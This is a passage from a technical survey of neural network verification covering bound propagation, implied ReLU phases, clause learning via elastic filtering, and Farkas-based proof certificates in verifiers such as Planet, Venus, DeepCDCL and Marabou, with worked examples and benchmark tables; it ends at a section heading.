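3. It recomputes lower and upper bounds for every hidden neuron.
4. It makes every open neuron active if its lower bound is above 0, and inactive if its upper bound is 0 or less.

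A neuron whose bounds allow only one phase is stable. Some neurons are stable from the start, and others become stable only in one branch of the search. Fixing their phases is theory propagation. It can cascade, because each newly fixed phase tightens the relaxation and may stabilise more neurons.

The second step is essential in the example because the two neurons are in the same layer, so neither feeds into the other. If the verifier only propagated bounds forwards from the original limits, the input to x3's neuron would still range from −0.5 to 2.5, and v3 would stay open.

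### Planet: bound propagation as unit propagation

Planet, the 2017 verifier built on MiniSat, appears to have been the first to treat this inference as a kind of unit propagation. It also handles MaxPool nodes, which are common in image networks and output the largest of their inputs. A MaxPool node's phase is the input it passes on. Planet has a Boolean variable for each possible phase of each node, and clauses that require each node to have exactly one phase.

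Ehlers explains the inference with two ReLU neurons, r1 and r2, that feed a MaxPool node m. Initial bounds put the output of r1 between 0 and 1.5 and the output of r2 between 0.1 and 2. Since r2's output is always positive, r2 must be active. If the solver then tentatively sets r1 to inactive, r1 outputs 0, which is less than r2's minimum of 0.1, so m must output the value of r2.

Information can also flow backwards. Suppose that r2's lower limit is 0, so its phase is open, but m's output must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Such limits can come from the query, because Planet includes the query's condition when it computes the initial bounds. If r1 is inactive, r2 must be active, since otherwise m would output 0.

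Planet finds both kinds of implication by passing limits through the network, which takes time proportional to the network's size. A linear program takes much longer, so Planet's main loop runs the cheap checks until they yield nothing more:

1. Run unit propagation on all clauses, including learned ones, and deal with any conflict.
2. Pass bounds through the network. If they imply new phases, return to step 1, because those phases may turn clauses into unit clauses.
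3. Solve a linear program to check the phases fixed so far. If it has no solution, learn a clause and return to step 1.
4. If every node has a phase, answer SAT. Otherwise guess a phase and return to step 1.

At each guess, Planet also runs a plain SAT solver to check that the clauses still have a solution, since unit propagation can miss a contradiction. If there is no solution, Planet reverses the guess.

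When a linear program has a solution, Planet gets extra information from it by minimizing the total output of the open ReLUs. The relaxation lets a neuron output more than its ReLU would, so minimizing the total makes many of the outputs match their ReLUs exactly. Planet records the phases of those neurons as compatible with the current ones, and skips the linear program if the SAT solver chooses them later.

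If the total cannot reach zero, at least one open ReLU must be active, and Planet can add a clause requiring this (networks with MaxPool nodes must meet an extra condition). But the clause has a literal for every phase fixed so far and another for every open ReLU, so it forces a phase only after almost all the open ReLUs have been fixed as inactive.

### How far Planet got

Ehlers ran Planet on a single thread of a laptop processor. The 500 collision queries came from a network with one layer of MaxPool nodes, 21 ReLUs and six inputs that describe two vehicles on curved paths. For each of 100 situations, he looked for the largest change to the inputs that could not alter the prediction. He repeatedly halved the range from 0 to 0.05 until he knew the answer to within 0.002, which took five queries per situation. Planet spent most of its time solving linear programs, even though they come late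 in the loop.

The other test was a network of 1,341 nodes that recognises handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. It has 48 MaxPool nodes with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs, which makes 2²¹⁰ phase combinations. (The paper gives 2¹⁶², which is an arithmetic error.) Ehlers searched for images that the network would classify as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. He also tested whether noise could make it read a particular 3 as a 4. In the noise queries, he kept the pixels near the edge of the image fixed.

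| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 by a margin of 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 35 | none | stopped after 4 hours |
| A 2 by a margin of 50 | no such image | 4 min 41 s |
| 3 read as 4, each pixel changed by up to 8% | impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| 3 read as 4, each pixel changed by up to 12% | none | stopped after 4 hours |
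| 3 read as 4, noise differs by up to 5% between neighbouring pixels | impossible | 9 min 2 s |

The smallest and largest margins were the easiest. A margin of 50 is probably so far from achievable that even loose bounds rule it out after a few guesses, while at 35 the bounds leave most phases open for much longer. Planet also settled the last query, even though it allows large changes to many pixels as long as they are smooth. The smoothness conditions are linear, so Planet can add them directly to the relaxation, which tightens it.

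Ehlers did not run Planet with the phase inference switched off, so these times do not show how much the inference contributed.

### What up-to-date bounds cost

NeuralSAT checks every open neuron for an implied phase after every decision. Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 4% and a median of 2%, although they note that SMT researchers generally consider such exhaustive checking inefficient. The outliers were large image networks with tens of thousands of neurons. The overhead is low because the verifier has to bound the hidden neurons anyway to bound the output. It then only has to compare those bounds with zero to find the stable neurons.

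Recomputing the bounds is the slow step, and the fastest verifiers have mostly avoided it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports that existing implementations compute the bounds of hidden neurons once, at the start, and improve only the output bound after each split. Such a verifier misses most implied phases, because the bounds that would reveal them never change. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

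Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 0.3 seconds with a shortcut that resembles the two-neuron calculation. The initial pass already expresses each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear formulas in the network's inputs. Each split adds a linear inequality, which the verifier uses to shrink the box of allowed inputs, one coordinate at a time. In the example, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 cuts the range of x2 from [−2, 2] to [0, 2]. The verifier then evaluates the stored formulas over the smaller box, without another pass through the network.

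A more thorough version tightens each neuron's bound directly under the new inequalities. Zhou and colleagues added these methods to α,β-CROWN and reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. That reduction includes all the effects of tighter bounds, which can fix more neurons' phases but can also prove the property outright.

### Solving for one neuron at a time

Bounds passed from layer to layer become somewhat looser at every open neuron. A verifier can avoid much of this by using an optimiser to find the lowest and highest input that a particular neuron can receive. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this stabilisation in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, and built it into VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT. In their example, a network with four hidden neurons, bound propagation puts one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. The optimiser raises the lower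 bound to 0, so the neuron must be active and VeriStable does not have to split on it.

The optimiser works on a model of the whole network together with the query and the phases fixed so far. As in the Gurobi encodings described earlier, each open neuron has a variable that must be 0 or 1. This is more precise than the triangle relaxation but can take exponential time to solve, so VeriStable limits the work:

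- It ranks the open neurons by how close one of their bounds is to zero, because those need the least tightening, and takes the top 64.
- For each of them it improves the bound nearer to zero, and tries the other bound only if the neuron is still open.
- If the optimiser fails to solve the model, the search continues without the improvement.

Duong, Xu and colleagues tested this on 51 queries about digit networks, chosen because two leading verifiers could not settle them within 200 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 4 of them in 15 minutes each, and stabilisation raised this to 6. In a version that also explored many branches at once, stabilisation raised the number solved from 14 to 38. Fixed phases make the search tree narrower, so each batch of branches covers a larger share of it.

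Stabilisation took a substantial part of the running time and fixed only a small percentage of neurons on average. It worked best early in the search, where it also saves the most work because a phase fixed near the top of the tree holds in every branch below it. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), NeuralSAT adopted the technique for that year's contest.

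### Implications between pairs of neurons

A verifier can also look for implications directly, before guessing either neuron's phase. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) do this in the verifier Venus, which they describe in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*. When one neuron's phase forces another's, they call this a dependency.

For two neurons in the same layer, Venus sets the input of one to exactly zero, where its phase changes, and computes bounds for the other. In the two-neuron network this works as follows:

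- If the input to x4's neuron is zero, then x2 = 1 − x1, and the input to x3's neuron is 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5.
- If the input to x3's neuron is zero, then x2 = x1 − 2, and the input to x4's neuron is 2x1 − 3, which is at most −1.

Suppose some allowed input made x4's neuron active and x3's inactive. Along a straight line from that input to a point where x4's neuron receives zero, the value x3's neuron receives would rise from zero or below to at least 0.5. It would equal zero at some point on the line where x4's neuron still received a positive value, which the second calculation rules out. So whenever x4's neuron is active, x3's is too.

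This implication can be written as the clause ¬v4 ∨ v3. If the SAT solver had started with this clause, unit propagation would have made v3 true as soon as v4 was true, without any arithmetic. The clause also makes v4 false if v3 is false.

Dependencies between neighbouring layers are simpler. Suppose a neuron's input is a − b, where a and b are outputs from the previous layer, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. The input lies between −1 and 2, so the neuron could be active or inactive. If the neuron that outputs b is inactive, then b is 0, the input lies between 0 and 2, and the neuron is active. Knowing that a neuron is active does not fix the phase of any neuron in the next layer, because an active neuron may still output a value close to zero.

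Venus looks for dependencies during the search because few exist at the start, when most neurons are open and their bounds are loose. It passes them to Gurobi as extra constraints. Checking every pair of neurons takes time proportional to the square of the layer width, and too many constraints slow Gurobi down. Venus performed best when it ran the analysis only about once every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

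Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect on 100 robustness queries about a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The average times cover only the images that every version of Venus verified.

| Added to the basic encoding | Queries solved | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| Dependencies | 98 | 25.8 | 9,729 |
| A tighter relaxation | 100 | 36.0 | 6,778 |
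| Both, plus splitting of the input region | 100 | 26.5 | 5,953 |

Using dependencies cut the average time by a third but did not solve any more queries. The tighter relaxation barely changed the average time but solved the two hardest queries.

Venus2, a successor described in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021), does compute dependencies in advance. It collects them in a graph, splits on the neuron whose two phases fix the most other neurons, and only then passes the subproblems to Gurobi. If one phase of a neuron leads through a chain of implications to both phases of another, Venus2 discards that branch.

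Venus2 solved all 25 hard queries about a network with six layers of 256 neurons, averaging 606 seconds. When it split on random neurons instead, it solved 18 and averaged 1,105 seconds. The time needed to choose a split can grow with the fourth power of the layer width, so Venus2 uses one graph for several splits. Two other verifiers still solved more of the digit queries within 100 seconds than Venus2 did. To avoid wasting effort on easy queries, Venus2 starts with Gurobi alone and builds the graph only if the search takes a long time.

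### Trying both phases

SAT solvers sometimes try both values of a variable to see what each one forces. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou et al., 2026) adapts this to ReLU phases. It splits a few candidate neurons on trial, one at a time, and propagates bounds in both branches of each split. Every input belongs to at least one branch, so the lower of another neuron's two lower bounds holds for all inputs. If that bound is zero or more, the other neuron is active in both branches, and the verifier can fix its phase permanently without committing to the trial split.

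The trials also help to choose the real split. In Marabou, a trial split that fixes *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Fixing five in each branch scores about 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8, because the branch with one fixed neuron would remain almost as hard as before. Trials are slow, so they are best run mainly near the top of the search tree. Davis and colleagues report that lookahead as a whole increased the number of solved queries by up to 57% across Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

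α,β-CROWN could not use the permanent phases, because its bounds sometimes get looser when they should get tighter. CROWN, the bound propagation method behind the tool, keeps only one lower bounding line for each open neuron and chooses it according to the neuron's bounds. Tighter bounds can change that choice to a line that suits the query less well. Unit propagation does not have this problem, because assigning more variables never reduces what the clauses force.

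### Where the analogy with unit propagation breaks down

Unit propagation finds every unit clause, but a verifier can miss an implied phase if its relaxation is too loose. The neuron in VeriStable's example was active for every relevant input, but bound propagation could not establish this because its estimate was off by 0.16. Two verifiers can therefore start from the same guess in the same network and derive different sets of implied phases.

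Missing an implied phase slows the verifier but does not make its answer wrong. Rounding errors can make it wrong, a problem SAT solvers do not have. Planet uses ordinary floating-point numbers and treats one value as larger than another only if they differ by at least 0.0001. Ehlers found no disagreement between Planet and Yices, which uses exact arithmetic, but a fixed margin does not guarantee correctness.

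Bound propagation also lacks an equivalent of watched literals, which let a SAT solver skip almost all its clauses after an assignment. Planet's pass takes time proportional to the size of the whole network, even if the new phase affects only a few neurons.

The most serious difference for clause learning is that a bound does not come with a short reason. In the two-neuron run, v4 was the only phase fixed when the verifier derived v3, so the reason had to be ¬v4 ∨ v3. Deeper in a search, when more phases are fixed, the only clause certain to be correct is the one that negates every phase fixed so far and adds the implied phase.

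Each constraint that Venus adds during its search contains the two neurons in a dependency and every phase that was fixed when Venus found that dependency. It is therefore a two-literal clause only if Venus found the dependency before the first split. If conflict analysis resolves with such a constraint as a reason, it adds all the earlier phases to the learned clause, including those that had nothing to do with the conflict.

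## Which fixed phases caused the dead end?

When bounds or a linear program rule out a set of phases, a verifier can always learn the full-path clause, which negates every decision on the failed path. To learn a shorter clause, it has to identify which of those phases the failure depends on.

### A network with three neurons

A new network makes the problem easy to see. It has three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and each input feeds one neuron:

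y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + 0.1·ReLU(x3)

The query is whether any input gives y ≥ 0.5. Every input with x1 = 1 does, so the answer is SAT, and the example only illustrates how a verifier can shorten a clause. As before, v1, v2 and v3 are each true when the corresponding neuron is active.

Suppose the verifier makes neuron 3 active at level 1, neuron 1 inactive at level 2 and neuron 2 inactive at level 3. The first two terms of y are now 0 and the third is at most 0.1, so y ≤ 0.1 and the path is a dead end. (A verifier that also passed the condition y ≥ 0.5 backwards through the network would have seen after level 2 that neuron 2 had to be active. This one only computes bounds forwards.)

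The full-path clause is ¬v3 ∨ v1 ∨ v2. But neuron 3 adds between 0 and 0.1 to y in either phase, so the conflict would have happened without the decision on v3. The shorter clause v1 ∨ v2 is therefore also correct, and it rules out two of the eight phase patterns, one more than the full-path clause.

### Why the full-path clause prunes nothing

After the dead end, three parts of the search tree are still open. In each of them, one literal of the full-path clause is already true:

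| Open part of the tree | Literal already true |
|---|---|
| 3 active, 1 inactive, 2 active | v2 |
| 3 active, 1 active | v1 |
| 3 inactive | ¬v3 |

A clause with a true literal cannot become false or force anything, so the full-path clause has no effect in any of the three. The same is true in every search tree. Any two branches separate at a split where a neuron is active in one and inactive in the other, so every open branch differs from the failed path in at least one decision. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) observe this about the constraints that their verifier derives from finished branches, and conclude that the verifier has to shorten these constraints before they are useful in an ordinary search.

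The short clause does prune the search. When the verifier makes neuron 1 inactive in the branch where neuron 3 is inactive, v1 ∨ v2 forces neuron 2 to be active, without the verifier computing any bounds. This saves one dead end, but the saving grows quickly with the number of irrelevant splits. Suppose there were ten neurons like neuron 3, with weights so small that together they added at most 0.4 to y, and the verifier split on all of them first. Without the short clause, it would run into the same conflict under each of their 1,024 phase combinations, and the clause would prevent all but the first of these conflicts.

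A shorter clause can also let the solver jump back further than a full-path clause, which takes it back only one level. If the verifier had fixed neuron 1, then neuron 3, then neuron 2, the literals of v1 ∨ v2 would have levels 1 and 3, so the solver would return to level 1 and undo the pointless split on neuron 3.

Full-path clauses can have an effect once the search leaves the original tree, for example after a restart, but it is usually small. If the verifier restarts and first makes neurons 1 and 2 inactive, the full-path clause forces neuron 3 to be inactive, but the bounds already show a conflict by then. Elsaleh and colleagues still use such clauses because their verifier passes them on to later queries, each of which starts a new tree. They take each clause directly from the list of decisions, accept that it may include phases that did not contribute to the conflict, and leave shortening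 the clauses to future work.

### Why the bounds do not reveal the cause

In the three-neuron network, anyone can see that neuron 3 is irrelevant. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the final bound is one number that the verifier has computed from thousands of others. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, a tutorial on linear and other programs that have no solution, has a small example of what gets lost. Take the constraint

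2x1 − 5x2 ≤ 10

with both variables between −10 and 10. Since 2x1 is at least −20, x2 must be at least −6. A solver replaces the old limit of −10 with −6 and carries on. The new limit depends on this constraint and on the lower limit of x1, but the solver stores only the number. If a contradiction turns up after a long series of such steps, Chinneck notes, it is difficult to work out which constraints produced it.

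A verifier could store with each bound the set of fixed phases used to derive it. The resulting clauses would be correct but often too long. In a typical network, each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, so after a few layers the sets would contain almost every phase fixed so far.

A record of which phases affected the bound also doesn't show which ones were necessary for the conflict. Suppose all three neurons in the example are inactive. Then y ≤ 0, and all three phases helped lower the bound to 0. But neuron 3's phase only lowered it from 0.1 to 0, and 0.1 was already well below 0.5, so the conflict would have occurred without that phase.

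### Infeasible subsets

People who write linear programs had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. A large model often has no solution because of a mistake, and its author needs to know which few constraints clash. *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (Chinneck and Dravnieks, 1991) presented a series of filters for finding an irreducible infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any one of them were removed. A model can contain several such subsets of different sizes, so an irreducible one is not always the smallest.

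In a verifier, the only candidates are the constraints from fixed phases. The weights, the input limits, the relaxation of each ReLU and the condition from the query all stay in place. On the failed path, "1 inactive" and "2 inactive" form an irreducible subset, because y could reach 1.1 if either neuron were free.

The simplest way to find such a subset is trial deletion, which Chinneck calls the deletion filter. It goes through the fixed phases one at a time, leaves one out, and solves the linear program again. If there is still no solution, the phase was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. On the failed path this takes three linear programs:

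1. Without "3 active", there is still no solution, so this phase stays out.
2. Without "1 inactive", there is a solution, so this phase goes back in.
3. Without "2 inactive", there is a solution, so this phase goes back in too.

The remaining clause is v1 ∨ v2. The result is always irreducible, but the filter must solve one linear program for every phase on the path, even if only a few of them caused the dead end.

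If more than one subset of the phases is contradictory, the order in which the verifier tries removing phases determines which subset is left, because phases tried earlier are more likely to be removed. A verifier could therefore try removing the most recent decisions first. The learned clause would then tend to contain early decisions, and the solver could jump back further.

### Elastic filtering, step by step

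The elastic filter searches directly for the phases that contribute to the dead end, rather than eliminating the irrelevant ones. It loosens every phase constraint by an adjustable amount, called a slack, and finds the least slack that makes the problem solvable. In Planet, Ehlers uses one slack per neuron.

In the example, a1, a2 and a3 are the outputs of the three neurons, and s1, s2 and s3 are their slacks, none of which may be negative:

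| Phase | Strict constraints | With slack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 inactive | a1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 0 | a1 ≤ s1 and x1 ≤ s1 |
| 2 inactive | a2 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 | a2 ≤ s2 and x2 ≤ s2 |
| 3 active | a3 ≤ x3 | a3 ≤ x3 + s3 |

The triangle relaxation of each neuron also remains in force, so even a neuron with a lot of slack cannot output more than 1. The filter then works in rounds:

1. It minimises s1 + s2 + s3. To reach y = 0.5, the network needs at least 0.4 from neurons 1 and 2 together, because neuron 3 can supply at most 0.1. The minimum is therefore 0.4. The solver can divide this between s1 and s2 as it likes, so suppose it returns s1 = 0.4 and s2 = 0.
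2. It fixes the largest slack, s1, at zero, which makes "1 inactive" strict again, and minimises the sum once more. Now neuron 2 has to supply the missing 0.4, so s2 = 0.4.
3. It fixes s2 at zero. With neurons 1 and 2 both strictly inactive, no value of s3 helps, because neuron 3 still cannot add more than 0.1. The linear program has no solution, and the filter stops.

The strict phases at this point are "1 inactive" and "2 inactive", which gives the clause v1 ∨ v2. Neuron 3 never needed slack, so the filter never made it strict.

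The loop always ends because there are finitely many phases and each round makes one more of them strict. There is always another phase to make strict while the loosened problem has a solution, because all the phases together have none and so at least one slack must be positive.

The filter also works on the path where all three neurons are inactive. One unit of slack on neuron 3 raises y by only 0.1, while one unit on neuron 1 or 2 raises it by 1. The repair with the least total slack therefore gives 0.5 to neuron 1 or 2, and the filter ends with the same two phases and the same clause, even though neuron 3's phase lowered the bound.

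Planet makes only the constraint with the most slack strict in each round, whereas the version in Chinneck's tutorial makes every constraint with positive slack strict. In each round before the last, every irreducible infeasible subset has at least one stretched member, because its constraints cannot all hold without slack. The tutorial's version therefore needs at most as many rounds before the last as the smallest such subset has constraints. Planet's version may need more rounds, but it never adds several phases at once when one would have been enough.

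Neither version guarantees an irreducible result. If the phases on a path clash in two separate ways, the filter may first make a phase from one clash strict, then find all the members of the other, and stop with one phase too many. Chinneck therefore recommends running the deletion filter on the output, which takes little computation because few constraints are left by then. Ehlers does not describe such a step, and Planet builds its clause directly from the strict phases.

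### How many linear programs each method needs

Chinneck's tutorial demonstrates the filters on a model with seven constraints, A to G, of which B, D and F clash. It also includes a third, additive method, which starts with no constraints and adds them in order until there is no solution. The last constraint added must belong to the clash, so the method keeps it and starts again with only the constraints it has kept, repeating this until those constraints clash by themselves.

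The table shows the number of linear programs in each case, excluding the one that revealed the dead end. The last column shows the number for a longer path under the same rules.

| Method | Three-neuron path | Chinneck's seven constraints | 40 phases, three of them needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion filter | 3 | 7 | 40 |
| Additive method | 7 | 15 | 9 to 120, depending on the order |
| Elastic filter, one constraint per round | 3 | 4 | 4, if it picks only those three |

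With three fixed phases, the elastic filter has no advantage over trial deletion. It helps when the path is long but only a few of its phases caused the dead end, which is also when a shorter clause is most useful. Each of its linear programs is somewhat harder to solve, though, because the solver must find the minimum and not just any feasible solution.

A program can also save work by adding or dropping constraints in groups. Adding constraints to an infeasible set cannot make it feasible, so the program can use binary search to find the point where a growing list first becomes infeasible. For 40 phases, this takes at most six linear programs per phase found, or about 20 to find three.

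For linear programs, Chinneck says that isolating the clash usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to discover it, because each program is almost the same as the one before and the solver can start from the previous result. The fraction may be larger for a verifier, which often discovers a dead end through quick bound propagation, without solving any linear program. Solving even four of them can then add a lot of computation.

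### What the filter may keep fixed

A shortened clause is correct only if the constraints that stay in place hold on every path, not just the failed one. This is easy to get wrong because a verifier tightens its bounds as it fixes phases, and the tighter bounds depend on those phases.

In the two-neuron network from earlier, making x4's neuron active raised the lower bound on the input of x3's neuron from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose a filter dropped the phase of x4's neuron but kept the bound of 0.5. This would imply that x3's neuron is active for every allowed input, which is false because that neuron's input is −0.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −2. On another query, a clause based on such a mistake could cause the verifier to miss a real counterexample.

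Planet avoids this by building its linear programs from bounds that it computed before the first split. It adds only the constraints for the fixed phases, each with a slack variable. This makes the relaxation looser, because the triangles of the open neurons stay as large as they were at the start. A conflict that depends on tighter bounds may then need more phases to explain it, or may not appear in the filter's linear program at all.

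The relaxation's errors also affect the filter. They cannot make a clause wrong, but the filter may keep a phase only because the relaxation is too loose to prove the dead end without it. The clause is then longer than it needs to be for the actual network, and further filtering with the same relaxation cannot shorten it.

### What Planet gained

Without the filter, Planet's clause would contain every phase fixed so far, including phases it had inferred. Ehlers observed that conflicts often involve relatively few nodes, and reported that filtering made the clauses "much shorter". He gave no lengths. He also did not run Planet without the filter, so the filter's effect on running time is unknown.

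He also considered the faster procedures that SMT solvers use to find a small clashing set. His experiments with Yices, which uses such a procedure, led him to think they were less suitable for networks, where a very large number of constraints do not depend on any phase. This evidence is weak because Yices also differed from Planet in using exact arithmetic and not treating neurons specially. Isac and colleagues later returned to the idea of avoiding repeated linear programs. They get the clause from the proof that the path is impossible, as the next section explains.

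### DeepCDCL: shortening clauses in the background

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEPCDCL*, tried elastic filtering in a newer verifier and found that it often took a lot of time. Their system, DeepCDCL, combines Marabou with Z3 as the SAT solver and Gurobi as the linear programming solver. Its main idea is that the search should not wait for the filter:

- Solver threads search for a counterexample. When one of them reaches a dead end, it puts the failed path into a shared pool and continues.
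- Analyser threads take paths from that pool, run the filter on them, and put the shortened clauses into a second pool.
- At the start of each step, every solver thread collects the new clauses, whichever thread's path they came from, and runs unit propagation.

The analysers use timestamps to work only on the latest path, because a clause about a part of the search the solver left long ago is less likely to help. DeepCDCL also learns the full-path clause at each dead end, and a clause for each phase that the bounds imply.

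Liu and colleagues also found that the filter's linear program sometimes still had a solution after every phase on the path had become strict, so the filter had gone through all its rounds without result. The likely cause is the looseness just described, since DeepCDCL also starts its filter from the initial constraints. They fixed this with a form of binary search that first makes all the phases strict. If the program still has a solution, DeepCDCL gives up on that path immediately.

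They compared DeepCDCL with Marabou, giving each 20 threads. In DeepCDCL's case, ten were solvers and ten were analysers.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 7 of various sizes |
| Time limit per query | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| UNSAT queries solved, compared with Marabou | 47 more | 4 more |
| SAT queries solved, compared with Marabou | 2 more | 6 fewer |
| Largest speedup on one query | 205 times | 1,478 times |

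DeepCDCL ran more than 100 times faster than Marabou on 11 ACAS Xu queries and at least 25% faster on 75 MNIST queries. Before the MNIST test, Liu and colleagues removed 97 of the 567 queries because a standard attack, which searches for counterexamples without trying to prove anything, had already found counterexamples to them. The remaining SAT queries were the harder ones. DeepCDCL solved three of them that Marabou could not, so it must have failed to solve nine that Marabou solved.

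Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to how the two programs search. Marabou spreads its threads widely across the search tree, so one of them may find a counterexample early. Once DeepCDCL enters a part of the tree that has no counterexample, it stays there until it has proved that there is none. Clause learning helps with that proof, but the effort is wasted if the counterexample is elsewhere.

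To show what the clauses can do, they traced one query about a digit network with two layers of 256 neurons. Marabou visited 179 states, 90 of them dead ends, and DeepCDCL visited 17 states with 5 dead ends. The reasoning involves three neurons, a, b and c:

1. DeepCDCL learns that a cannot be active.
2. It learns that a cannot be inactive while b is active. Since a must be inactive, b must be inactive too.
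3. It jumps back almost to the top of the tree and adds "b inactive". With this constraint, Marabou's bounds show that c cannot be active.
4. It learns that a and c cannot both be inactive. But they have to be, so there is no counterexample.

These clauses have only one or two literals, although the network has 512 neurons. The full-path clauses would have contained every split above each dead end, and the solver could not have combined them so quickly. This example illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how often such short clauses occur, because it is a single query and its perturbation radius of 0.05 was not among the three radii in the main test.

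The overall results are also hard to attribute to clause learning, because DeepCDCL changed two other things. It splits the input region a limited number of times before relying on phases alone, and it uses a leaner version of Marabou's data structures for backtracking. Liu and colleagues say that input splitting speeds up verification significantly, especially when there are few inputs. The gain in solved queries was far larger on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, than on MNIST networks, which have 784, as one would expect if much of the gain came from input splitting. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with clause learning switched off, which would have shown how much it contributed.

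### A proposal without experiments

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) combines learned clauses with other reusable facts. It attaches a Boolean label, called a guard, to each phase constraint and learns clauses over these guards. Each clause needs a certificate, a list of multipliers that a separate program can check using exact fractions.

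This makes a learned clause easier to trust, but not shorter. Gokavarapu defines a "conflict core" as any subset of the active guards whose constraints have no solution. The set of all active guards fits that definition, so the full-path clause is still allowed. The paper says that a conflict often depends on only some of the guards, but gives no procedure for finding a small core.

The more original part concerns numerical facts. When a verifier splits an input region in two and proves an upper bound on the same quantity in each half, the larger bound holds for the whole region. The verifier can store this bound as a linear constraint with its own certificate. According to the paper, it can reuse the constraint globally, but that is safe only if the region was the entire input range, since the bound may fail outside the region. Elsewhere the paper does require proof that a constraint holds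 everywhere before the verifier shares it.

Gokavarapu's paper has no experiments or software. Gokavarapu does recommend how to run an evaluation, including separate tests without any learning, with linear constraints only, and with conflict clauses only. The DeepCDCL paper lacks this kind of comparison.

The one worked example is a network with a single input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

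The relaxation proves the property y ≤ 1 without fixing any phase, since the first term is at most 1 and the second can only lower y. There is therefore no conflict clause to learn. Splitting the input range at 0.5 gives y ≤ 0 on one half and y ≤ 1 on the other, and merging them gives the same bound as the relaxation, y ≤ 1.

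## Can the clause be read off a proof, and can it be trusted?

Elastic filtering solves extra linear programs to find which phases caused a dead end. But a linear programming solver that reports no solution has already found a contradiction, and with some bookkeeping it can record which constraints produced it. A verifier can read the learned clause from that record, and a separate program can use the record to check the clause. The check is worth doing because one wrong clause can affect the whole search.

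### A contradiction as a list of weights

Marabou writes the linear part of a query as A·V = 0 with l ≤ V ≤ u. V lists all the variables, each row of A is one equation between them, and l and u hold their lower and upper limits. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, state a version of Farkas' lemma for systems of this form. Multiply each row by some weight and add up the results, which gives a single expression

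c1x1 + c2x2 + … + cnxn

This expression is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. By the lemma, the system has no solution exactly when some choice of weights makes this largest value negative.

If the largest value of the weighted sum is negative, the system has no solution, because a solution would make every row zero and therefore the sum zero. The converse, that suitable weights exist whenever the system has no solution, is harder to prove.

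In the three-neuron network, the dead end had neuron 3 active and neurons 1 and 2 inactive, while the query required y ≥ 0.5. With a1, a2 and a3 as the neurons' outputs, the row for the network's output is

a1 + a2 + 0.1a3 − y = 0

Give this row a weight of 1 and every other row a weight of 0. The largest value is then 0 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so there is no solution. The calculation uses four limits:

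| Limit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| a1 ≤ 0 | the decision to make neuron 1 inactive |
| a2 ≤ 0 | the decision to make neuron 2 inactive |
| a3 ≤ 1 | the input range |
| y ≥ 0.5 | the query |

Only two of them come from decisions, so the clause is v1 ∨ v2. This method finds the same clause as the elastic filter without the three additional linear programs that the filter needed.

In 2007, before the idea was used in verifiers, Tobias Achterberg applied it to mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. When a subproblem had no solution, he used the weights to find a set of branching decisions that explained the failure, then derived a new constraint from those decisions.

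The weights can still include a decision that the contradiction does not depend on, such as neuron 3's phase when all three neurons are inactive. That decision sets the limit on a3 to 0, so the total is −0.5 and the clause becomes v1 ∨ v2 ∨ v3. If the verifier restores the limit of 1 from the input range, the total rises to −0.4. This is still negative, so the verifier can drop v3. The check takes one addition instead of a linear program, but it tests only one list of weights, and a different list might give a shorter clause.

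### Recording the weights

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to record these weights. This works because simplex repeatedly adds multiples of some equations to others, so every equation it produces is a weighted sum of the original equations.

Their example is a chain of two neurons with inputs x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. When both neurons are active, simplex derives the equation b2 = −2x1 + 2x2, where b2 is the input to the second neuron. The right-hand side is at most −2, but an active neuron's input cannot be negative. The multipliers that produced the equation therefore prove that this branch has no solution.

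Marabou keeps a list of weights for each limit it derives and updates the list whenever it tightens the limit. If a variable's upper limit falls below its lower limit, the difference between the two lists gives the weights for the contradiction. The proof for a whole query is a tree in which each fork is a split and each leaf holds a contradiction.

On ACAS Xu queries, recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query. Isac and colleagues already suggested that the technique could be a basis for clause learning.

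### Tracing a contradiction back to its causes

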